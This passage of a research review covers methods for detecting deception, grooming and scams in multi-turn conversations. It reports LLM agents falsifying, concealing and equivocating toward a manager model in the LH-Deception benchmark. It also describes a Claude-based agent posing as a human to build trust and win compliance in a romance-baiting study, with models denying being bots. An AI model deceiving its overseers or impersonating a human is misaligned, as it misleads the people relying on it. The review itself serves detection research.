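The deceptive speaker can also be an AI agent whose user has no harmful aim. In *LH-Deception* ("LH" stands for "long-horizon"), Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated an AI consultant that has to complete 14 connected tasks for a startup, such as analyzing user research and planning a launch. Its manager, also a language model, reviews each attempt at a task and can ask for up to three. About half of the tasks come with an unexpected event that makes it harder to be honest. For instance, some survey data may be missing, or investors may threaten to withdraw unless a report arrives in two weeks.

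After the last task, a third model, GPT-5, audits the record. It goes through the attempts one at a time and has the full history available for each. For every attempt it decides whether the consultant deceived the manager and, if so, how:

- Falsification is inventing facts or contradicting known ones.
- Concealment is leaving out known facts that matter.
- Equivocation is being deliberately vague to avoid an unfavorable answer.

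The auditor also rates severity from 0 to 4, states its confidence and quotes evidence. Its instructions limit deception to cases with a plausible intent to mislead for advantage, so an ordinary arithmetic mistake shouldn't count. The auditor must also treat only the company's own files as reliable. A consultant who presents an outside figure as if it came from those files is guilty of falsification, even though many people would call that a hallucination, where a model makes something up without any aim.

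One expert spent three hours checking a full record of 16 attempts and agreed with the auditor on 15. They disagreed about a numerical target that the consultant itself had proposed, which the auditor treated as a false citation and the expert considered a harmless suggestion. In a larger check, three experts labeled 155 attempts from ten records, and Cohen's kappa between the auditor and the human labels was 0.73. If about half of the attempts were deceptive, the auditor and the human labels agreed on roughly 87 percent of them all and disagreed on about 20. An audit like this is reliable enough to compare models but not to prove that a particular report was dishonest.

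Across 11 models from 2024 and 2025, the share of attempts in which the auditor found deception ranged from 21 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79 percent for an early-2025 version of DeepSeek V3. Models that needed more attempts to satisfy the manager also had higher deception rates. Xu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that weaker models are more likely to fake success because they struggle to meet the requirements.

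Reading the full record can reveal deception that is not visible in a single attempt. In one case, the manager repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to state which round of research each citation came from. The model replied that it had "internalized the requirements" but kept citing incorrectly. That reply looks cooperative on its own, and a reader can see that it is misleading only by comparing it with the manager's earlier warnings and the model's citations.

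To measure how often this matters, the researchers also ran an auditor that judged only the step immediately after each event.

| Consultant | Deception found in the single step | Deception found with the full history |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.2% | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 31.1% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.5% | 79.3% |

The increase averages 7.1 percentage points. It is clear for GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 but small enough to be due to chance for the other two models. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also write that up to 12.6 percent of the additional cases were omissions or misstatements that came several turns after the event. That number equals the whole increase for GPT-4o, from 51.1 to 63.7 percent, so it probably doesn't measure delayed cases.

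A higher rate is an improvement only if the extra findings are correct, and the human checks didn't compare the two auditors. The full history may have helped the auditor find real inconsistencies, or made it more suspicious in general. The history also includes the manager's feedback, in which the manager may already have accused the consultant of lying. The instructions tell the auditor to judge independently, but such an accusation may still influence it. This also weakens the paper's finding that deception erodes trust, because the manager and the auditor may have reacted to the same errors.

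The auditor would also work differently in live use. Its instructions include the whole record for every attempt, even what happened afterward, so a contradiction in the tenth task can expose a lie in the third. A live scorer would have to wait for the contradiction, and the manager might act on the lie before then.

### Measuring the listener's false beliefs

All of these methods judge what the speaker wrote. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, instead measure what the listener ends up believing. This can catch a speaker who misleads without stating anything false, for example by mentioning only the good features of a house.

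The measure, called belief misalignment, starts from a list of facts, each either true (1) or false (0). The listener gives each fact a probability before and after the conversation. If *φ* is the list of true values, *b*₀ the beliefs at the start, *b*ₙ the beliefs at the end and *n* the number of messages the speaker sent, then

misalignment = (|*φ* − *b*ₙ| − |*φ* − *b*₀|) / *n*,

where |*φ* − *b*| adds up the distance between belief and truth over all the facts. The result is positive if the conversation moved the listener away from the truth.

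In the help-desk chat, suppose the only fact scored is whether the caller is the new employee, and she is not. If the desk's belief that she is rises from 0.5 to 0.9 over her six messages, misalignment is (0.9 − 0.5)/6, or about 0.07. Now add three facts that she states truthfully: the employee's name, staff number and department. If all four beliefs rise from 0.5 to 0.9, the total distance from the truth falls from 2.0 to 1.2, and misalignment is about −0.13. The negative value means that the desk's beliefs have moved closer to the truth overall, even though she has deceived it about who she is.

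As the example shows, the choice of facts matters because a good pretext consists mostly of true details that support one false claim, and the formula weights every fact equally. An operator could give the caller's identity much more weight, but would have to decide in advance which facts were crucial.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested the measure on simulated conversations in which a model sells a house, gives advice on nutrition, asks for a donation or bargains over items. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of these conversations were. The table shows how well each measure correlated with their ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

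| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Size of the change in belief, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Share of messages a model judged deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of messages with false information | 0.609 |
| A model's average rating of deceptiveness | 0.584 |

With 60 conversations, the difference between the first two measures is too small to be sure of. It is clearer that both measures based on the listener's beliefs did better than all three based on individual messages. This fits the idea that people judge deception by its overall effect, although these conversations contain no impostors.

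Abdulhai and colleagues also used the measure as a penalty in training. In the house-selling task, belief misalignment (rescaled to 0–1) fell from 0.49 for a standard version of Llama to 0.11 for the version trained with the penalty. They describe the drop in performance as insignificant, but the average task score fell from 0.53 to 0.40.

The measure has two problems as a live scorer. It requires the true facts, and a help desk doesn't know the most important one. It also requires the listener's beliefs, which Abdulhai and colleagues had a language model estimate from the conversation. They modeled the listener as someone who believes nearly everything the speaker states, so a skeptical person's beliefs might be quite different.

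## Records of real scams and grooming

Records of real conversations contain the pace, small talk and dead ends of real manipulation, whereas simulated manipulators follow a researcher's instructions. Research on such records began with child grooming, in which an adult builds a relationship with a child to exploit the child sexually.

### Grooming in chat logs

PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012*, a public competition, asked researchers to identify the predators in a set of chat logs, along with the lines most typical of their behavior. The grooming chats came from the Perverted Justice Foundation, whose trained adult volunteers posed as children in chat rooms to help the authorities convict offenders. The harmless chats came from public chat channels and from Omegle, a chat site for strangers, and included sexual conversations between consenting adults. The organizers split each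 chat wherever it paused for more than 25 minutes, which produced about 222,000 segments, 2.58 percent of them from grooming chats. According to *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020), most entrants worked in two stages, using information about conversations to judge the users in them.

Most of this work aimed to identify completed grooming for prosecution. In *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021) set out to raise an alarm while the chat is still going on, which is harder. A finished chat contains the explicit requests, and a detector has to judge it only once. A live detector has to decide after every message without seeing later ones, and grooming chats often begin with an exchange of personal details that looks like any two people getting to know each other. It also can't mark a chat as safe and stop monitoring it, because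 a predator could wait through a long harmless opening, so every message is another chance for a false alarm.

The competition's segments were unsuitable for testing this because they were short and out of order. Vogt and colleagues built a dataset called PANC by combining the competition's harmless segments with 497 complete grooming chats, also from Perverted Justice. The complete chats average 2,075 messages. Their detector uses BERT, a small language model, to classify the latest 50 messages each time a new one arrives. It raises an alarm only when the number of positive results among the last ten classifications reaches a threshold, which they set to five, so that a single positive classification can't trigger it.

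### Putting a price on delay

To reward early alarms, Vogt and colleagues used a measure called latency-weighted F1. If the alarm comes after *l* messages, the penalty is

penalty(*l*) = 2/(1 + exp(−*p*(*l* − 1))) − 1.

The delay penalty is zero after the first message and approaches 1 as the delay grows. The detector's speed is one minus the median penalty over the grooming chats it catches, and its final score is F1 times speed.

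The constant *p* sets how fast the penalty grows. By convention, the penalty reaches 0.5 at the median chat length, but for these chats that would be 1,055 messages, which Vogt and colleagues considered far too late. In chats where earlier researchers had labeled each message, they found that the first 90 messages typically included about 20 grooming messages, so they set the penalty to reach 0.5 at 90 messages. An alarm after 18 messages then gets a penalty of about 0.10, and one after 200 gets about 0.84. Their best detector had a median delay of 18 messages. Its F1 of 0.89 and speed of 0.91 gave a final score of 0.81.

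Because speed is based on a median, a detector that caught 51 chats at the first message and another 49 after a thousand messages would have a perfect speed. With a fixed *p*, detection at message 90 also counts the same in every chat, although the point at which 20 grooming messages had accumulated had a standard deviation of about 200 messages. Speed and F1, the two halves of the score, also come from different tests. Vogt and colleagues measured speed on complete grooming chats but calculated F1 from segments because they had no complete harmless chats.

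### When an early alarm counts as wrong

An, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, trained the same kind of detector and tested it on 69 complete grooming chats and 11,733 harmless segments. They labeled each turn, meaning a single message, as risky if it introduced sexual topics or moved toward a meeting, and as harmless if it only exchanged personal information or fitted none of the stages of grooming. They counted an alarm in a grooming chat as correct only if the detector raised it at a risky message.

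They also built two detectors, both trained on labels for individual messages. The second, SCoRL, adds reinforcement learning. It earns a reward for raising an alarm at a risky message, and a larger one if the alarm is early. It loses as much for an alarm at a harmless message. If it stays silent to the end of a chat, it gains a full point if the chat was harmless and loses a full point if it was grooming.

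The first three columns of figures below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | Harmless segments flagged | Grooming chats caught, of 69 | Alarms at a risky message | Precision, any alarm in a grooming chat | Precision, risky messages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogt and colleagues' design | about 250 (2.1%) | 69 | about 15 | 0.215 | 0.047 |
| Trained on message labels | about 40 (0.3%) | 69 | about 22 | 0.633 | 0.202 |
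| SCoRL | about 56 (0.5%) | 68 | 59 | 0.548 | 0.475 |

The first design had a precision of 0.82 in the original tests. Much of the drop comes from grooming being rarer here. It made up about 11 percent of the original test segments, but only 0.6 percent of these chats. When An and colleagues kept only ten harmless segments for each grooming chat, precision under their stricter rule rose from 0.047 to 0.188 with the same detector.

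Which detector does best also depends on the measure. The simpler detector, trained on message labels, did best by the ordinary definitions of a miss and a false alarm. SCoRL did best only when an alarm had to come at a risky message. This stricter rule counts an alarm during small talk as a mistake even if the chat later turns into grooming. That seems odd, since an alarm then would protect the child most, but some of the simpler detector's early alarms may have been responses to the style of the source. Nearly half of its alarms came at messages that fitted none of the stages, and all the grooming chats came from one organization's volunteers, while the harmless ones came from elsewhere.

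The harmless segments are also short, averaging 36 messages, compared with 2,050 for the grooming chats. Two friends may easily exchange 2,000 messages, or about 56 segments. If each segment carried an independent 0.5 percent risk of a false alarm, SCoRL would flag about 24 percent of such friendships, and the first detector, at 2.1 percent, would flag about 70 percent. False alarms would probably cluster, which would lower both figures, but the published rates still don't apply to long friendships.

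The groomers in these logs were real, but adult volunteers posed as the children. Vogt and colleagues cite linguistic research finding that chats with decoys lack the forceful persuasion and extortion that occur in chats with real victims. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) warns that detectors trained on sting operations may generalize badly. *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (Bihani and Rayz, 2025) compared chats involving real victims, police officers and decoys, and found that trained models missed predators who used indirect or coded language.

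Better data is hard to get because many countries forbid even possessing sexual chats with children, but companies that run chat services have real conversations. In The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025), the safety chief of the game platform Roblox says that its older filters looked at one or a few lines, while grooming becomes apparent over a very long period. Roblox (2025) credits its newer system, Sentinel, with helping staff submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation in the first half of that year, but this count doesn't show how many cases the system missed.

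### From complaints to conversations

Scam researchers have more data to work with, because victims and intended victims can publicly describe what happened to them. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) started from 177,989 reports that people submitted between February 2024 and November 2025 to the Scam Tracker of the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organization.

Most of the reports don't contain a usable conversation. Some are emotional accounts with few details, and others describe a single message. GPT-4o-mini picked out 25,402 reports that seemed to contain an exchange between a scammer and a target. Removing those with fewer than two rounds of engagement left 13,007, and removing empty or malformed records left 11,573, or 6.5 percent of the original reports.

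Another language model, MiniMax-2.5, divided each conversation into three stages:

1. In initial contact, the scammer reaches the target.
2. In engagement, the scammer builds trust and applies pressure over several rounds.
3. In termination, the scammer tries to get money, information or compliance.

It also linked each of the scammer's actions to the words in the report and to at least one psychological technique, such as urgency or authority. Another model checked the results. Three reviewers scored 200 examples on an eight-point scale, and the average was 7.10 before that check and 7.37 after it.

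Sun and colleagues discarded any action that had no psychological technique attached. In their example, a scammer's message with a link is discarded, but a threat to suspend an account is kept. This matters a lot for gradual manipulation because harmless-looking messages are the most likely to drop out, so the reconstructed conversations probably look more manipulative per message than the originals.

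### Predicting when a scam will close

The first *PreScam* task is to predict, after each turn, whether the scam is about to enter its last stage. Every conversation is a scam, so the AUROC measures how well a method distinguishes turns close to the last stage from earlier turns, rather than scams from legitimate conversations. Alert time is the number of turns between the first alarm and the last stage, with each threshold set for a 10 percent false-positive rate.

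| Predictor | AUROC | Alert time, in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the conversation only | 0.776 | 1.76 |
| Word frequencies with a simple classifier | 0.811 | 1.58 |
| BERT, trained on these conversations | 0.834 | 1.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no training examples | 0.699 | 1.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no training examples | 0.674 | 1.80 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no training examples | 0.633 | 2.03 |

A rule that used only how far the conversation had gone beat all the general-purpose language models. Training on the text improved on that rule by at most about six points of AUROC.

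In the second task, language models predict what the scammer will do in the rest of the conversation, starting once a separate classifier is at least 90 percent confident that it is a scam. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 79 percent of the scammer's later actions and 54 percent of the psychological techniques. These figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because a model that lists more actions has more chances to be right. DeepSeek V3.2 predicted 76 percent of the actual actions, but only 54 percent of the actions it predicted occurred. When Sun and colleagues told the models exactly how many actions remained, Claude's figure for actions fell from 79 to 64 percent and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 65 to 40 percent.

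Sun and colleagues conclude that models pick up individual cues but struggle to follow how a scam escalates. The second task gives this some support, since the models often guessed the general direction without getting the steps right. The first task is weaker evidence, because the position rule had learned from four fifths of the data how long these reconstructed scams usually last, while the language models were given no examples. The task also penalizes a scorer for recognizing a scam too soon. A scorer that gave every scam the highest possible score from the first message would have an AUROC of 0.5, even though an operator who wanted to warn people would want exactly those scores. Grok may be an example, since it had the lowest AUROC and gave the longest warning. The general-purpose models in the first task also all date from 2025 or earlier.

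### Hearing about the scam second-hand

A bank usually can't see the scammer's messages, but it may notice an unusual payment and call the customer to ask about it. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a customer first confirms his name and account, then mentions paying a utility bill with $500 in gift cards, and only afterward explains that someone had threatened to cut off his power. The customer is honest but doesn't yet know he has been scammed, and the evidence emerges as the bank asks more questions.

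Their system, EARS, follows this conversation and tries to identify the type of scam. A turn is one utterance from the bank's agent and one from the customer. EARS first sorts what the customer says into three phases: unrelated talk such as greetings, background such as identity checks, and evidence of a scam. It labels the conversation legitimate until it finds evidence. A second classifier then uses everything the customer has said so far, along with information about the phases, to choose among the scam types. This classifier had first learned the types from 37,569 written reports to the same Scam Tracker.

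Evidence first appeared, on average, in the fourth of about thirteen turns. At that point, EARS identified the type correctly in 56 to 58 percent of cases, depending on which language model it used. One turn later, accuracy had risen by 11 to 16 percentage points, to roughly 70 percent. Later gains were smaller, and accuracy reached 78 to 79 percent after six turns. Ma, Yanai and colleagues conclude that EARS typically finds the right type within one or two turns of the first evidence. A bank that can ask one more question should therefore probably do so before acting on the label.

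GPT-5.4, given five labeled examples in its prompt, identified the type correctly in 54 percent of turns overall, compared with 75 percent for the best version of EARS. Replacing the predicted phases with the correct ones would have raised EARS's accuracy by only about four points, so few of its errors come from misjudging when the evidence begins.

The 1,115 training and test conversations are synthetic, although the paper's summary calls them real-world. Charm Security, a fraud-prevention company, generated them from real investigation calls because privacy rules prevented it from sharing the calls. Every conversation is about a scam, and "legitimate" is only the label for turns before the evidence appears. The results therefore don't show how EARS would treat a customer who bought gift cards for a family party. Later turns may also be easier to classify because the customer is repeating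 the agent's conclusion rather than adding evidence. In the gift-card example, the bank's agent eventually tells the customer that it was probably an impostor scam, and EARS can then read that conclusion in the customer's next words.

### Carrying a summary forward

Some scams last for months, and rereading the whole conversation after every message takes more and more computation. The detector in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* keeps a written summary instead. After the first three messages, one language model summarizes what has happened, who the sender claims to be, who the sender seems to be and how serious the threat is. It updates the summary every five messages if it finds no threat and every two if the threat is high. Another model then judges the conversation from the summary, the most recent messages and the results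 of any checks on links or phone numbers.

The developers tested it on two collections, counting each message as a turn. LoveFraud02 contains 83 real conversations between a researcher and romance fraudsters posing as soldiers, doctors and the like. Their median length is 469 messages, after the developers removed everything that followed a completed fraud. ConScamBench-278, which the developers assembled, has 128 scams of eight types and 150 harmless conversations. ChatGPT wrote 18 of the scams, and the other 110 are real.

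The detector flagged all 83 romance frauds, after a median of six messages. On ConScamBench-278 it flagged 108 of the 110 real scams and all 18 generated ones, and raised four false alarms. One of the missed scams read like a conversation between acquaintances and never reached a request for money, and the other ended soon after a supposed wrong number.

The detector flagged 4 of the 150 harmless conversations, an overall false-positive rate of 2.7 percent. According to the developers' error analysis, all four were among the 15 conversations they had written to resemble scams. The other 135 come from general dialogue collections and have little in common with scams. The false-positive rate on the scam-like conversations was therefore 27 percent, though with so few conversations the true rate could be far lower or higher. In a further test with 76 harmless conversations that opened the way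 scams do, the detector flagged five, or 6.6 percent. Two of those five were among the ten friendly exchanges that began with a wrong number.

Detection at six messages on LoveFraud02 is impressively early, but the collection has no conversations between honest strangers getting to know each other online, so we can't tell whether the detector was picking up on fraud or would flag any stranger who kept talking.

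### How much the summary helps

The developers compared several ways of giving the same language model the conversation.

| Method | Scams caught, ConScamBench-278 | False-positive rate, ConScamBench-278 | Scams caught, LoveFraud02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last six messages, judged once | 60.9% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Full transcript, judged once | 96.9% | 1.3% | 97.6% |
| System without the summary | 96.1% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
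| Complete system | 98.4% | 2.7% | 100% |

The baseline in the first row processed only the end of each conversation, so it is weak evidence for the developers' claim that a detector needs the summary to connect distant messages. The system without the summary processed each conversation from the start and still caught 95 percent of the romance frauds. Most of the gap between the baseline and the full system therefore seems to come from monitoring throughout, which gives a detector many chances to detect a fraud. Adding the summary caught four more of the 83 frauds and moved the average alarm from message 14 to message 9.

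The complete system caught two more scams on each collection than reading the full transcript did, and raised two more false alarms on ConScamBench-278. These differences are too small to show that either method is more accurate. The summary has a clearer advantage in token use on long conversations. On LoveFraud02, it takes about 94,000 tokens per conversation, while rereading the history every three messages would take about 2.1 million. On the short conversations in ConScamBench-278, however, the summary used about twice as many tokens as the full history. The longest transcript here is about 58,000 tokens, which many current models can accept, although the developers also argue that long transcripts don't fit into a model's input.

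A model using only the summary, without the rest of the system, caught 93.8 percent of the scams in ConScamBench-278. The developers attribute its errors to details missing from the summary, such as a late change of direction or an identity that didn't match an earlier one.

Whoever summarizes a conversation in progress has to decide what matters before knowing how it will end. In the help-desk chat, a summary after the third message might record that a new employee is asking about login codes. This omits her change of phone, which becomes important three messages later, and presents her claim to be an employee as fact. A model that later reads "new employee" cannot tell that nobody checked. Keeping the original messages so that a scorer can reread them when the risk rises would reduce this problem, but would take some extra storage and computation.

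### Whose conversations enter the records

*PreScam* and EARS both rely on people who chose to report a scam, so they miss victims who never realized that a recruiter or a bank employee was an impostor. Those who do report have often avoided losing money. In the analysis by Ma, Yanai and colleagues, most reports in every category mentioned no financial loss. The share that did was highest for scams that exploit personal relationships, at nearly half. In the simulations by Kumarage and colleagues, scams that partly succeeded were the hardest to detect. If real scams are similar, testing a scorer on reports will overstate how well it detects scams that succeed.

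People also write these reports after they know how the scam ended. They are likely to remember the threat and the strange payment method but forget twenty minutes of pleasant conversation. They may also get the order of events wrong and summarize weeks of messages in one sentence. A score for how early a model predicts a scam's outcome therefore depends partly on how the victim told the story.

Transcripts don't depend on memory, but they have their own bias. ConScamBench-278 takes its real scams from places where people had posted them, including forums for scam-baiters, who knowingly play along with scammers to waste their time. A scam-baiter may ask questions that no real victim would. The developers also accepted a conversation only if it matched a documented pattern for its type, which would tend to exclude new methods.

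Honest conversations that resemble scams are the hardest to find. *PreScam*, LoveFraud02 and the EARS conversations contain none. People don't post their chats with a real recruiter who needed a bank account number, or with a stranger who texted the wrong number and became a friend. A new employee who really changed phones over the weekend has no reason to publish her conversation with the help desk. Without conversations like hers, researchers can't measure how often a scorer would lock out honest employees.

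## Experiments with people

Experiments with volunteers can include the honest conversations that scam records lack, because the researchers know who is lying. These experiments also show how well people detect deception without a scorer, and whether a correct warning changes what they believe.

### Telling lies from truths

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without training or aids. The judges were right 54 percent of the time on average. They recognized 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies. A scorer with the same results would have a miss rate of 53 percent and a false-positive rate of 39 percent, which correspond to an AUROC of about 0.56 under the assumption of normal scores used earlier for *PsychoPass*.

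*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of the same data, calls an even mix of lies and truths ubiquitous in these experiments. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when lies are rarer, as they are in most of life. *Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews* cites truth-default theory, which holds that people believe others unless something makes them suspicious. The theory predicts accuracy near 100 percent where almost everyone is honest, but someone who believed everything would also be nearly 100 percent accurate there without ever catching a liar.

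### Lies in a long game

Diplomacy is a board game in which players negotiate in private, form alliances and betray them. Peskov and colleagues (2020) collected the messages from 12 complete games. Senders marked which of their messages were lies, and recipients marked which they thought were lies. *PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the data contain 17,289 messages, of which about 4.5 percent are lies.

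A program that called every message truthful would be 95.5 percent accurate on these games. Bond and DePaulo's judges, at their usual error rates, would be only about 60 percent accurate but would catch nearly half of the lies. Kuwar and colleagues therefore use macro F1, which averages the F1 for lies and the F1 for truths. Calling every message truthful gives an F1 of 0.98 for truths and zero for lies, so its macro F1 is 0.49.

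Their best model scored 0.60, about what a model would score if it caught a quarter of the lies and a quarter of its flags were correct. Three of the six models they compared it with scored between 0.49 and 0.51, which is no real improvement on labeling everything truthful.

It isn't clear how much conversational context helps. Peskov and colleagues found that a model using context and the balance of power between players predicted lies nearly as well as the players did. In the later tests, models with a recurrent network, which is designed to use the order of its inputs, reached at most 0.55. The model that reached 0.60 has no recurrent network and combines the text of a message with features such as hedging words and the players' scores. However, Kuwar and colleagues also gave it a different training objective and a tuned threshold, so its higher score doesn't show that context is useless.

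*Should I Trust You?* (2025) tests a detector on 1,000 Diplomacy messages, 80 of them lies. Lies are nearly twice as common in this sample as in the full data, so the detector's precision would be lower across whole games.

### Recognizing scams without help

People judging possible scams seem to lean toward suspicion. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* includes a study in which 100 people each judged 12 conversations, half of them scams. They identified 73.5 percent of the scams but recognized only 49.5 percent of the harmless conversations. They didn't call all the other harmless conversations scams, since 21.6 percent of all answers were "not sure", which counted as wrong. The question may also have made people suspicious by raising the possibility of a scam.

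In *Making Sense of Scams*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to judge ten romance scams and ten harmless conversations matched in topic, length and style. Participants read one message and its reply at a time and could decide whenever they felt ready. Without help, they caught 67 percent of the scams, with a precision of 56 percent. Assuming an even mix of scams and harmless conversations, these figures imply that they also flagged about 53 percent of the harmless ones.

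Alerts for scam-related keywords barely helped. Another hint showed how closely the two speakers matched in words, grammar, meaning and subject. In 47 real romance scams, Mao and colleagues had found that the match in meaning and subject fell over the last ten rounds before the first request for money, while the match in words and grammar stayed level. With all four measures on screen, participants caught 83 percent of the scams, and precision rose to 81 percent. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 19 percent.

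The improvement is large, but each participant judged only four conversations with each kind of hint, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, though the increase in confidence was. More confidence without a proven gain in accuracy could be harmful, because a confident person may stop checking. Mao and colleagues looked for the falling match only in scams, so conversations with honest friends who change the subject might show it too.

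### A week with a person and an AI

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks, then steers the target toward a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could do the trust-building. Unlike the simulated victims in earlier experiments, its participants were real people, who believed they were getting to know two other people online.

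Each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One was a person from the first author's university who had received six hours of training. The other was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Software around the model delayed its replies, broke up long messages, added typos and restarted the conversation after long silences. Both partners followed a friendly seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

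Of 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They gave the AI higher scores than the human partner for overall trust (*p* = 0.007) and emotional trust (*p* = 0.004). Scores for perceived reliability and on a scale for online trust did not differ significantly. Ten participants (46 percent) installed the app for the AI, and four (18 percent) installed it for the human.

Gressel and colleagues call the difference in compliance significant but report no test for it. With numbers this small, an exact paired test would give *p* below 0.05 only if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI. The requests also differed; the human recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app. The trust result is stronger, but it compares the AI with briefly trained university staff, not with professional scammers.

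Some participants briefly suspected that their AI partner wasn't human, but nearly all of them decided it was human. Asking it would not have helped. Gressel and colleagues put five plain questions, such as "Are you a bot?", to three leading models instructed to pose as a person, and all 300 answers kept up the pretense.

After the experiment, the researchers told the 22 participants that one of their partners had been an AI, and 20 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Another reason may be that choosing between two partners, when one is known to be an AI, is much easier than becoming suspicious unprompted. If so, a warning could help by making people consider whether they are talking to an AI, even without giving them new evidence.

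### Safety filters on romance-baiting chats

Gressel and colleagues also ran three safety filters on scam conversations. OpenAI's moderation tool and Google's Perspective mainly detect toxic or harmful language, such as harassment, and neither company designed its tool to detect fraud. Llama Guard 3 covers more, including nonviolent crimes, so it has some chance of detecting a scam.

The researchers tested the filters on synthetic conversations, not the participants' chats. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 conversations of each type, and experts reviewed 40 percent of the romance-baiting ones. Those conversations cover seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and end before anyone asks for money. The filters scored each turn separately, and the researchers used the any-turn rule to decide whether to flag the conversation.

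| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% flagged | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The paper reports a detection rate of 0.0 percent for the filters on romance-baiting conversations, because the researchers judged every flag to be a mistake. In one case, OpenAI's tool labeled affectionate teasing as harassment. The usual definition of recall counts a flag whatever the reason for it, and by that definition the tool caught 18.8 percent of the conversations. But these conversations average roughly 280 turns, so a false alarm on about one turn in 1,300 would be enough to produce that figure.

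Llama Guard's results are more informative than those of the two toxicity tools. It flagged most of the scams that contained threats or suspicious payments, but almost none of the conversations in which the scammer was still only being kind. A cumulative scorer might do better. Gressel and colleagues recommend looking for rapid intimacy followed by a shift to money, but they didn't test a cumulative scorer.

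A separate scorer might never receive both the friendly opening of a scam and the later request for money. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, and the interviewees described moving promising targets to encrypted apps early on. Once a target trusts the scammer, a senior colleague takes over to extract the money. A dating site might therefore have only the opening messages, and a company whose model writes the friendly messages might never process the request for money.

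### Warnings during a simulated call

Phone scams leave less time for a warning. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a detector from 571 real Korean calls in which scammers posed as prosecutors. Given part of a call, it decides whether the call is a scam, predicts the caller's next line and explains the caller's aim. The best version, a 10.8-billion-parameter model, was 98 percent accurate, compared with 90 percent for GPT-4o without special training.

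The paper gives false positives and misses as shares of all test examples. If half of the test examples were harmless, as in the full dataset, the detector flagged about 2 percent of the harmless ones and missed about 2 percent of the scams. GPT-4o missed almost no scams but flagged about 20 percent of the harmless examples.

The harmless calls are all legitimate police summonses, which is a better test than comparing scams with small talk. But the scam calls follow much the same script as one another, and the harmless ones may follow a template too. In two published examples, an officer with the same name calls from the traffic departments of two different police stations. The 98 percent result may therefore show how well the detector recognizes this script, and scams that use a new pretext could be much harder to detect.

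Kim and colleagues then played a simulated scam call to 90 adults, 30 in each of three groups. Participants heard and read the call, which had 40 lines in five stages. One group received no alerts. A second received a single warning in the fourth stage, when the caller asked for financial information. The third received predictions of the caller's next line throughout, along with the message "Warning!! This is a scam call", a police logo and an alert tone. The researchers had selected predictions that were accurate.

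After each stage, participants rated the caller from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "not sure" and higher numbers meant a scammer.

| Stage of the call | No alert | One warning | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing a fake case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| Alleging the listener's involvement | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| Setting up a recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| Asking for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
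| Announcing a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The groups differed significantly only in the last two stages (*p* = 0.039 and 0.024). Kim and colleagues conclude that predictions work better than a single warning, which they say had no significant effect. But they tested the single warning on ratings averaged over all five stages, three of which came before the warning appeared. In the final stage, the group with one warning scored 1.2 points higher than the group with none (*p* of about 0.02 in a simple test using the published averages and standard deviations). The predictions added only 0.1 points to the effect of one warning at that stage, so most of the late benefit may come from being warned at all.

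The researchers had told everyone that the call might be a scam, and suspicion started at 5.07 even in the group without alerts. People who answer a real call may be much less suspicious, so the trial doesn't show how large the effect would be for them. It also measured suspicion, not whether anyone would hang up or keep their money. Nobody heard a legitimate call, so the trial doesn't show whether the warnings made people better at recognizing scammers or only more suspicious of any caller.

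### From a correct score to a protected person

A scorer protects someone only if its warning arrives before they act and they then follow it. If a scorer warns about 98 percent of scams, 80 percent of those warnings arrive in time, and 85 percent of the people warned in time follow them, it protects about 67 percent of targets. The delay-sensitive measures used for grooming chats account for the timing of warnings but not for whether people follow them.

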